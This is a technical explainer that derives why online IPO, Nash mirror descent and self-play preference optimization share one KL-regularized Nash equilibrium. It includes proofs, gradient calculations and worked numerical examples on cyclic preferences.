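# How online IPO, Nash mirror descent and self-play preference optimization share an equilibrium

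## Preference games and the regularized equilibrium

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The methods differ in where they get their pairs and in what loss they minimize. Identity preference optimization (IPO) began as a supervised loss on a fixed dataset. Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD) comes from game theory, and in self-play a model competes against a copy of itself. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that IPO and self-play have the same equilibrium when IPO draws its pairs from the model being trained. That equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of a game defined in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko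 and colleagues, 2024). The proof requires a few definitions and one short calculation, which is used twice.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

We fix one prompt and a finite set of possible responses. A policy π is a probability distribution over those responses, and π(y) is the probability that the model answers with y. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, but the arguments apply to each prompt separately, so we need only consider one. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

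The preference function p(y≻y') gives the probability that a rater picked at random prefers y to y'. Calandriello and colleagues ask only one thing of it:

p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1,

which forces p(y≻y) = 1/2. In practice p is either a classifier trained on human comparisons or a language model prompted to act as judge. Averaging over an opponent's responses gives the win rate of a response against a policy, and averaging once more gives the win rate of one policy against another:

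p(y≻π) = Σ_y' π(y') p(y≻y'),  p(π≻π') = Σ_y π(y) p(y≻π').

Every policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, so we assume from now on that π_ref gives every response some probability. With two responses and a 50–50 reference, the divergence is 0.19 for an 80–20 policy and log 2, about 0.69, for a policy that puts all its probability on one response.

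Most work on preferences adds a strong assumption about p. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a scalar reward r(y) and that

p(y≻y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds that a rater prefers y equal the difference in rewards. A difference of log 4, about 1.39, means 80% of raters prefer y. Because these differences add, the model also predicts preferences between pairs nobody has compared. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, then A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

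### The RLHF solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model in two steps. It first fits r to the observed comparisons by maximum likelihood. Then it looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where τ > 0 is the regularization strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and without a brake the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

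This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substitute that for r(y) in the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π_r, so π_r is the unique maximizer. The RLHF solution is therefore π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where ∝ means "proportional to". As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding a constant to every reward changes neither the preferences nor the policy.

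The calculation works with any fixed numbers assigned to the responses, so it does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

(A warning for anyone who goes to the originals: Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, and so do Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. Munos and colleagues keep τ but write μ for the reference policy.)

### Why preferences can run in cycles

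A reward ranks all responses on a single scale, but a group's preferences need not fit such a ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the average preferences, which p records, form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

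Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle. This reward only has to get the order right, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward must also match the percentages, so it can fail even where there is no cycle. For example, if A beats B and B beats C at 0.8 each, and A beats C at 0.7, the order is consistent, but Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C at 0.94.

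When preferences form a cycle, the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with the same three groups of raters. If the dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fit ranks A first. With two-thirds majorities, it would also predict that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. If a different pair is missing, a different response ranks first.

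How often this happens is less clear. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that if three or more raters draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Two qualifications limit what this implies for practice.

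The theorem assumes that no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, and it counts cycles among any responses, including those that nobody would want.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested actual judges in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight language models compare 50 items in every possible pairing on each of four tasks: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. On the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies were larger than any single ranking plus random noise could explain, and they remained after controlling for the wording of the prompt and the order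 of the options. The test also counts triples whose order is consistent but whose percentages don't fit a noisy ranking, so it doesn't measure cycles alone. Chawla and colleagues suspect that each model averages over several coherent rankings, much as a population of raters does. Their fits support this unevenly. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks. Still, language models often serve as the raters in preference training, so a cyclic preference function is a realistic input.

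### From a reward to a game

Without a reward, one could still train a policy to maximize its win rate against a fixed opponent, but choosing the opponent is difficult because the best policy depends on it. In the cycle above, the best reply to a model that always answers B is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B.

Preferences between policies can be cyclic even when preferences between responses are not. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a classic set of dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. One policy picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

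Game theory deals with this by letting the opponent choose a policy too. Each player's payoff is its win rate over the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The two win rates sum to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists as long as the players may randomize.

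Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, named the resulting policy the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. The guarantee of one half follows from the game's symmetry, since neither player has an advantage. If one response beats each of the others by a majority (a Condorcet winner), always giving that response is the only von Neumann winner. Liu and colleagues showed the converse, again leaving ties aside, that the equilibrium always plays a single response only if a Condorcet winner exists. In their example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time, so the equilibrium always plays the fourth.

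That example also exposes a weakness. A response with a 51% majority takes all the probability, exactly as it would with 99%.

### The regularized preference game

Munos and colleagues added the KL penalty from RLHF to the game. When the players choose π₁ and π₂, the first receives

p(π₁≻π₂) − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref),

and the second receives the same expression with the roles exchanged. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference and collects what the other pays, which keeps the sum of the payoffs at one. Their motives resemble those in RLHF. A learned preference model is more trustworthy on the kind of responses the reference policy produces, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. The penalty also makes each player's payoff strictly concave in its own policy, and from this they proved that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any τ > 0.

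To find it, first hold the opponent fixed at some policy μ. The opponent's KL term is now a constant, and the player is left to maximize

Σ_y π(y) p(y≻μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate p(y≻μ) in place of the reward r(y). Against a fixed opponent the win rate is just a fixed number for each response, so the earlier calculation applies without change, and the best response is

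π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻μ)/τ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, whereas rewards in RLHF are unbounded. A best response can therefore change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ) relative to the reference policy, or about 7.4 when τ = 0.5.

Now bring the opponent back to life. Because the game is symmetric, exchanging the two policies of an equilibrium gives another equilibrium, and because there is only one, the two policies must be the same. The equilibrium policy is thus a best response to itself. Setting μ = π gives

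π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻π)/τ).

Conversely, a policy that satisfies this equation is a best response to itself, so the game is at equilibrium when both players use it. Calandriello and colleagues derive the same condition from the IPO loss.

The equation looks like the RLHF solution but is harder to use, since π appears on both sides. One cannot compute the right-hand side without already having the answer, and training has to approach it step by step. Comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant and often makes the condition easier to check:

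log(π(y)/π(y')) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) + [p(y≻π) − p(y'≻π)]/τ.

The promise that comes with this equilibrium is weaker than the von Neumann winner's. For any rival π', the equilibrium policy π satisfies

p(π≻π') ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π‖π_ref) − τ KL(π'‖π_ref).

The regularized equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy that is at least as close to the reference policy, but a policy further from the reference may beat it more than half the time.

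Some papers call this policy the quantal response equilibrium, after a 1995 proposal by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which players make mistakes, but seldom ones that greatly reduce their payoff. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use the term for a Nash equilibrium in which each player also gets a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading out its choices. This definition fits exactly when the reference policy is uniform, because the KL penalty is then a constant minus the entropy. For other reference policies, Sokota and colleagues use the term "regularized equilibria", while Zhou and colleagues and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) use "quantal response equilibrium" in both cases. According to the 2026 paper, every game-theoretic algorithm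 it discusses targets this policy.

### Two worked examples

In the first example there are two responses, and raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8. The reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.5. Let a be the probability that the policy answers A. The two win rates are

p(A≻π) = 0.5a + 0.8(1 − a),  p(B≻π) = 0.2a + 0.5(1 − a).

The difference between the two is 0.3 for every policy, because a cancels. The reference policy adds log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the equilibrium log-odds of A over B are 0.3/τ = 0.6. The probability of A is therefore σ(0.6), or about 65%.

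A policy that always answers A would win about 61% of the time against this equilibrium, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69, against 0.04 for the equilibrium policy. After both players' penalties, a player who switched to it would get a payoff of about 0.28, well below the 0.5 from staying at the equilibrium. A smaller τ weakens the penalty, so at τ = 0.1 the equilibrium policy answers A about 95% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the von Neumann winner, which always answers A. With the penalty, the size of the majority also matters. If raters preferred A with probability 0.51, the log-odds of A at τ = 0.5 would be only 0.02.

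In the second example, preferences among three responses form a cycle, and the reference is again uniform. Each entry is the probability that raters prefer the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the uniform policy, every response has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The exponential factor is therefore the same for all three, so the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation is also the uniform policy. Since the game has only one equilibrium, the uniform policy is the equilibrium for every value of τ.

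The judge in this example must itself be inconsistent, because averaging consistent raters could not produce a cycle this strong. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three links, so the three averaged probabilities could total at most 2, and here they total 2.4. The equilibrium does not depend on the exact probability, though, and is the same for a cycle at 2/3.

When the opponent's policy is not uniform, the preference cycle affects the best response. Suppose the opponent answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The win rates against it are 0.5 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.575 for C. At τ = 0.5, the best response gives C about 38%, A 33% and B 28%. C gets the most probability because it beats A, the opponent's most frequent answer.

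## How online IPO arrives at the Nash equilibrium

Identity preference optimization began without a game. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, took a fixed data policy μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, and looked for the policy that maximizes

p(π≻μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

Up to a constant, this is a player's payoff in the regularized preference game when the opponent always plays μ. The solution is therefore the best response to μ:

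π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻μ)/τ).

IPO belongs to a family of objectives in which the policy maximizes the average of some increasing function of p(y≻y'). It is named for the function it uses, the identity, so it maximizes the average preference probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, using the log-odds instead gives RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose the identity because log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty and can then outweigh any KL penalty, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

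Reinforcement learning could maximize this objective with p(y≻μ) as the reward, but it would need an estimate of every response's win rate. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) had already turned the RLHF solution into a supervised loss on pairs of responses. IPO does the same for the best response to μ.

### From a win rate to a squared loss

Write a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for how far the policy has raised or lowered a response relative to the reference, and

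h(y, y') = a(y) − a(y')

for the gap between two responses. Comparing two responses, as before, turns the best-response formula into a condition on every pair:

h(y, y') = [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ.

The natural loss is the average squared violation of this condition,

L(π) = E[(h(y, y') − [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ)²],

where y and y' are independent draws from μ. A shorter form is useful later. Let e(y) = a(y) − p(y≻μ)/τ. The quantity inside the square is e(y) − e(y'), and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so L(π) is twice the variance of e(y) under μ. It is zero exactly when e(y) is the same for every response that μ can produce, which is the best-response formula again.

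For each pair, though, the dataset records only one verdict, I, rather than win rates. I is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with I and minimize E[(h(y, y') − I/τ)²]. This substitution isn't obviously valid, because the average verdict for a given pair is p(y≻y'), which generally doesn't equal p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ).

The substitution is nevertheless harmless, because the two losses differ only by a constant. Expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without h do not involve π, so only the cross terms need checking. For the verdicts,

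E[h I] = E[a(y) p(y≻μ)] − E[a(y') (1 − p(y'≻μ))] = E[a(y) (2p(y≻μ) − 1)].

For the win rates,

E[h (p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ))] = 2E[a(y) p(y≻μ)] − 2E[a(y)] E[p(y≻μ)].

The average win rate of μ against itself is 1/2, so the second expression equals the first. The argument holds only if both responses come independently from the same policy, so it fails for a dataset that pairs one model's answers with another's.

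Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders, as winner against loser with I = 1 and as loser against winner with I = 0. Let y⁺ be the winner, y⁻ the loser and h = h(y⁺, y⁻). Averaging the two orders gives

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the last term leaves the offline IPO loss:

E[(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²].

Every comparison pulls the gap between winner and loser towards the same number, 1/(2τ), however large the majority. The size of the majority affects the average target because comparisons won by the less preferred response pull the gap in the opposite direction. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the target for A's gap over B is 1 in 80% of comparisons and −1 in the rest. The average is 0.6, which equals the equilibrium log-odds in the earlier two-response example.

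In the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8, the average target is 0.6 for A over B, B over C and C over A. No policy can meet all three targets, because the gaps around a cycle add up to zero. On data from a uniform policy, the least-squares fit sets each gap to zero. In general, the fit for each response averages its targets over the responses it is compared with in the data, which turns the pairwise preference p(y≻y') into the win rate p(y≻μ).

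*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss with labels of 0 and 1 and a target of 1/(2τ) times the label. Read literally, this halves the targets and leads to the equilibrium for 2τ. The paper's gradient formula has the right scale, which corresponds to labels of 1 and −1.

### Drawing the pairs from the current policy

Calandriello and colleagues changed where the pairs come from. In online IPO, the policy being trained writes both responses, and the loss is

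E[(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²], with y and y' drawn from sg[π].

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient". The current policy generates the data, but differentiation treats the data as if they came from a fixed μ. In the implementation, the policy generates two new responses to each prompt, and a learned preference model supplies p(y≻y'). The loss weights the two possible outcomes by p and 1 − p. After a gradient step, the updated policy generates the next pairs. Expanding the square, multiplying by τ and dropping the constant leaves τh² − h for each ordered pair. The −h term widens the gap between winner and loser, while the τh² term penalizes departure from the reference.

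To see where this process can stop, give each response its own adjustable logit s(y), with π(y) ∝ exp(s(y)). Since L(π) is twice the variance of e(y), its derivative with respect to s(y) for a fixed μ is

4μ(y) [e(y) − ē],

where ē is the average of e under μ. Online IPO has the same derivative with π in place of μ:

4π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − p(y≻π)/τ − ē].

Every π(y) is positive, so the gradient vanishes only if log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − p(y≻π)/τ takes the same value for all responses. That means

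π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻π)/τ),

which is the equation of the regularized equilibrium. This is Proposition 4.1 of Calandriello and colleagues, and they remark that it may be surprising, since nothing in the motivation for offline IPO involves a game. It's less surprising once one reads offline IPO as a way to compute the best response to whoever wrote the data. If the policy writes its own data, it can stay where it is only if it is already the best response to itself. (A stronger result, that the expected gradient matches the self-play gradient at every policy, needs a separate proof.)

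To see the gradient away from equilibrium in the cyclic example, suppose the current policy is the earlier opponent, which answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, again with τ = 0.5. The derivatives are about 0.69 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.50 for C, so gradient descent lowers A and raises the other two, C the most. All three derivatives are zero only at the uniform policy.

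### What the stopped gradient does

Calandriello and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is a stationary point of the online loss. On the data that the equilibrium policy generates, no other policy has a lower loss. They call the equilibrium the "minimiser" of the online loss, but the data change whenever the policy does, so there is no fixed function to minimize. When each policy generates its own data, the equilibrium policy does not in general have the lowest loss.

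Return to the two-response example, where raters prefer A with probability 0.8 and the reference is uniform, and take τ = 0.1. The target gap is now 5. Let a be the probability of answering A and ℓ its log-odds. When the two sampled responses are the same, their gap is zero and the loss is 25 whatever the policy. When they differ, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a), the average loss is ℓ² − 6ℓ + 25. Altogether the loss is

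25 + 2a(1 − a)(ℓ² − 6ℓ).

At the equilibrium, ℓ = 3, so the policy answers A about 95% of the time, and its loss is about 24.2. A policy that answers A only 78% of the time has a lower loss, about 22.9. Its average loss on pairs of different responses is higher, 18.9 against 16 at equilibrium. But it produces such pairs 34% of the time instead of 9%, so fewer of its pairs are identical responses, which always have a loss of 25.

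If gradients flowed through the sampling, training would lower this combined loss and, starting from the uniform reference, stop at 78%. With the gradient stopped, training continues to 95%. The measured loss on fresh samples falls from 25 to 22.9, then rises to 24.2 as the policy approaches equilibrium, so a rising loss in online IPO need not indicate a problem.

The general reason lies in the constant that separates the offline IPO loss from L(π). That constant is

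[1/4 − 2 Var(p(y≻μ))]/τ²,

where the variance is over responses drawn from μ. It doesn't depend on π while μ stays fixed, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues needed no more than that. Once μ is π itself, it changes with the policy. At the equilibrium L and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient that included the sampling would consist entirely of this leftover term. It would push the policy towards responses with more widely spread win rates, which has nothing to do with being preferred.

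If we computed the win rates and used L directly, the equilibrium would have a loss of zero, the lowest possible, even with gradients flowing through the sampling. But so would any policy that always gives the same response, since e(y) has no variance when there is only one y. Stopping the gradient is simpler and matches the game, in which a player chooses a best response while the opponent's policy stays fixed.

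### Why there is only one equilibrium

Online IPO is therefore stationary at a policy exactly when that policy satisfies the equilibrium equation. If several policies satisfied the equation, two training runs could stop at different ones. Munos and colleagues used a concavity argument to prove that only one does, but there is also a short proof directly from the equation.

Suppose π and π̃ both satisfy it. Take logarithms and subtract:

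log(π(y)/π̃(y)) = [p(y≻π) − p(y≻π̃)]/τ + c,

where c collects the two normalizing constants. Let d(y) = π(y) − π̃(y), multiply both sides by d(y) and sum over all responses. The constant c disappears because d sums to zero. The left side becomes

KL(π‖π̃) + KL(π̃‖π),

and the right side becomes

(1/τ) Σ_y Σ_y' d(y) p(y≻y') d(y').

Exchanging the names y and y' leaves this double sum unchanged, so we can replace p(y≻y') with the average of p(y≻y') and p(y'≻y), which is always 1/2. The right side is then (Σ_y d(y))²/(2τ), which is zero, so the two KL divergences add up to zero. Since neither can be negative, both are zero, and π and π̃ are the same policy.

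The proof doesn't require preferences to form a consistent ranking, so it holds even when they contain cycles. It also holds for any positive τ. At τ = 0, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if raters are indifferent among all responses, every policy is a von Neumann winner, but with any positive τ the reference policy is the only equilibrium.

The argument requires the condition p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1. If a judge gave a response 1 point for matching the opponent's answer and 0 otherwise, then with two responses, a uniform reference and τ below 1/2, the equation would have three solutions: the uniform policy and two that each choose one response most of the time. A language model judge that tends to favor the first response shown can also violate the condition. Averaging its verdicts over both orders restores the condition.

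*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead proves uniqueness with a training algorithm. If a policy is an equilibrium, the algorithm's sequence of policies converges to it, and a sequence can't have two limits, so there can be only one equilibrium. The proof from the equation is more elementary and doesn't depend on how the policy is trained. It shows only that there is at most one solution, but the best-response formula maps the set of policies continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, and a solution exists.

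### What the assumptions do

Calandriello and colleagues assume a finite set of responses. This holds for a language model with a maximum response length, though the set is very large. Finiteness keeps the sums simple and makes Brouwer's theorem applicable. The closed form depends less on finiteness, because win rates never exceed 1 and so the normalizing constant cannot exceed exp(1/τ).

Full support matters more because the offline loss constrains only responses that appear in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which μ produces the first two equally often and never the third. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but doesn't constrain the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it. Their uniqueness theorem therefore assumes that μ and π_ref cover the same responses.

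Online IPO meets this requirement automatically as long as the policy gives every response some probability. It can still come close to failing, because the gradient contains the factor π(y), so a response the policy almost never produces gets almost no correction. A policy that always gave one answer would get no gradient, whether or not the answer was good. The equilibrium is never such a policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that each of its probabilities is within a factor of exp(1/τ) of the reference policy's. This limit is loose at τ = 0.1, where the factor is about 22,000.

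In the proof, we also gave each response its own logit, which let us set each derivative to zero separately. This setup is called a tabular softmax policy, and Zhou and colleagues use it too.

In a neural network, one parameter affects the probabilities of many responses, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the derivatives for the individual responses. This sum can be zero even when the derivatives are not. The equilibrium is still a stationary point if the network can represent it, but it may no longer be the only one.

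## Why the online IPO gradient equals the self-play gradient

Even if we know where online IPO can stop, we don't know whether it gets there or by what route, because two training methods can share a fixed point and have different gradients. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD with a mixing weight β above zero are an example. Training can even move away from a fixed point. If we reversed the sign of every self-play update, the regularized equilibrium would still be a stationary point, but the policy would move away from it.

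Calandriello and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that the expected gradients of online IPO and self-play point in the same direction at every policy, so the methods differ only in step size and sampling noise. The result holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network. A network may have stationary points other than the equilibrium, but these are the same for both methods.

### The self-play gradient

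In self-play, the policy takes a gradient step on its own payoff against a frozen copy of itself. The copy's KL term is a constant, which leaves

p(π≻sg[π]) − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), everything can be written in terms of the vector ∇log π(y), known as the score. It points in the direction that makes y more probable. Probabilities always sum to one, so the score averages to zero under π:

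Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Adding the same constant to every response's payoff therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *RSPO*, a framework for self-play with different regularizers, to subtract a baseline of 1/2 from every win rate. They choose 1/2 because it is the average win rate once training has converged. By symmetry, a policy's average win rate against itself is also 1/2 at every earlier step.

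As before, let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The gradient of the win rate is the average of p(y≻π) ∇log π(y). The product rule gives two terms for the KL divergence, the average of a(y) ∇log π(y) and the average score, which is zero. The self-play gradient is therefore

g = E[(p(y≻π) − τ a(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

### Expanding the IPO loss

Now draw two responses from π, and write h for the gap a(y) − a(y') and p for p(y≻y'). With probability p the rater prefers y, and the loss is (h − 1/(2τ))². Otherwise y' wins, the gap between winner and loser is −h, and the loss is (h + 1/(2τ))². The average over the two verdicts is

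p (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))² = h² − (2p − 1)h/τ + 1/(4τ²).

Because of the stop-gradient, differentiation acts only on h. The reference policy is fixed, so ∇h = ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'), and the gradient of the online IPO loss is

2E[h ∇h] − (2/τ) E[(p − 1/2) ∇h].

Each of h, p − 1/2 and ∇h changes sign when y and y' trade places. For p − 1/2 this is the symmetry condition p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1. The two responses are independent draws from the same policy, so exchanging their names doesn't change an expectation. The ∇log π(y') half of ∇h therefore contributes exactly as much as the ∇log π(y) half:

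E[h ∇h] = 2E[h ∇log π(y)],
E[(p − 1/2) ∇h] = 2E[(p − 1/2) ∇log π(y)].

Next, average over y'. This turns h into a(y) minus a constant, and p − 1/2 into p(y≻π) − 1/2. Both constants multiply the average score and disappear:

E[h ∇log π(y)] = E[a(y) ∇log π(y)],
E[(p − 1/2) ∇log π(y)] = E[p(y≻π) ∇log π(y)].

Substituting these back gives

4E[a(y) ∇log π(y)] − (4/τ) E[p(y≻π) ∇log π(y)] = −(4/τ) g.

The minus sign is there because IPO minimizes a loss while self-play maximizes a payoff.

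Less obviously, the squared gap h² acts as a KL penalty. The average of h² is twice the variance of the log-ratio a(y), whereas the KL divergence is the mean of a(y). *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) draws a similar contrast between IPO, which penalizes the variance of a log-ratio, and its own method, which penalizes a mean. But when the samples come from the current policy and no gradient flows through the sampling, the gradient of the average of h² is exactly four times the gradient of the KL divergence.

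The equality depends on sampling each batch from the current policy. If training takes several gradient steps on one batch, the policy after the first step differs from the one that generated the batch. Its scores then no longer average to zero under the sampling distribution, and the equality becomes approximate.

### The constant and the learning rate

Calandriello and colleagues give the constant as 2/τ rather than 4/τ. Their calculation weights each ordered pair by p(y≻y') alone, so it includes only the cases in which y wins. Their loss also includes the cases in which y' wins, which contribute equally. The discrepancy is harmless because it only changes the effective learning rate by a factor of two.

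The factor 1/τ matters more. A gradient step on the IPO loss with learning rate η is, on average, a self-play step with learning rate 4η/τ, or 2η/τ in their convention. At η = 0.01, the equivalent self-play rate is 0.4 for τ = 0.1 and 0.04 for τ = 1. Varying τ at a fixed η therefore also changes the effective learning rate, and so does switching between IPO and a policy-gradient method at the same nominal rate.

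The code of Calandriello and colleagues largely avoids this problem by multiplying the loss by τ, which makes the expected gradient −4g for any τ. Their optimizer, AdaFactor, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor would mostly cancel anyway.

### One gradient in numbers

In the earlier two-response example, raters prefer A with probability 0.8, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.5. The equilibrium policy answers A about 65% of the time. If training has overshot and the policy answers A 80% of the time, its single parameter, the log-odds of A, is log 4, or about 1.39. The score is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

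| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability π(y) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Win rate p(y≻π) | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Log-ratio a(y) | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| p(y≻π) − τ a(y) | 0.325 | 0.718 |
| Score | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Multiplying the first and last two rows and adding gives

g = 0.8 × 0.325 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.718 × 0.8 ≈ −0.063.

Raters still prefer A, but the KL penalty outweighs the preference, and self-play lowers the log-odds.

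In IPO, pairs of identical responses contribute no gradient. The two responses differ 32% of the time, and the average loss on such a pair is ℓ² − 1.2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the log-odds. Its derivative at ℓ = 1.39 is about 1.57, and multiplying by 0.32 gives an IPO gradient of 0.50. This is 4/τ = 8 times the self-play gradient with the sign reversed, so gradient descent on the IPO loss also lowers the log-odds.

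For a general τ, the self-play gradient is a(1 − a)(0.3 − τℓ) and the IPO gradient is 4a(1 − a)(ℓ − 0.3/τ), where a is now the probability of A. Both are zero at ℓ = 0.3/τ. At a fixed learning rate, self-play's pull towards that point weakens in proportion to τ as τ decreases, while the pull of the unscaled IPO loss does not.

### The same update on every pair

Methods with the same expected gradient may still differ on each sample. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that here they needn't. (Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. The version for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory has Tiapkin and colleagues' new title, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.)

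The comparison is with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which samples a response and multiplies its score by its reward. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the leave-one-out version samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others. This makes the gradient less noisy. It adds no bias, according to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), because the baseline is independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the formula for any number of responses, with the KL penalty included in the reward. For two responses with rewards R and R', it reduces to

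½ (R − R')(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')).

Tiapkin and colleagues use a pairwise update of this form. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Written for gradient ascent, and without the factor ½, their update is

(I − 1/2 − τh) ∇h.

On the same pair with the same verdict, the IPO loss is (h − (I − 1/2)/τ)², and its gradient is

2(h − (I − 1/2)/τ) ∇h = −(2/τ)(I − 1/2 − τh) ∇h.

The two updates are therefore proportional on every sampled pair, not just on average. The pairwise update averages to 2g, which gives the constant 4/τ again. The only other difference is that Tiapkin and colleagues clip the factor I − 1/2 − τh to a fixed range for their convergence analysis, while online IPO does not.

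In the 80–20 example, τh is 0.69 for the pair A, B. If A wins, the factor is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the update lowers A's probability even though the rater preferred A. This happens because the gap of 1.39 already exceeds the IPO target of 1/(2τ) = 1. If B wins, the factor is −1.19 and the update lowers A's probability much more.

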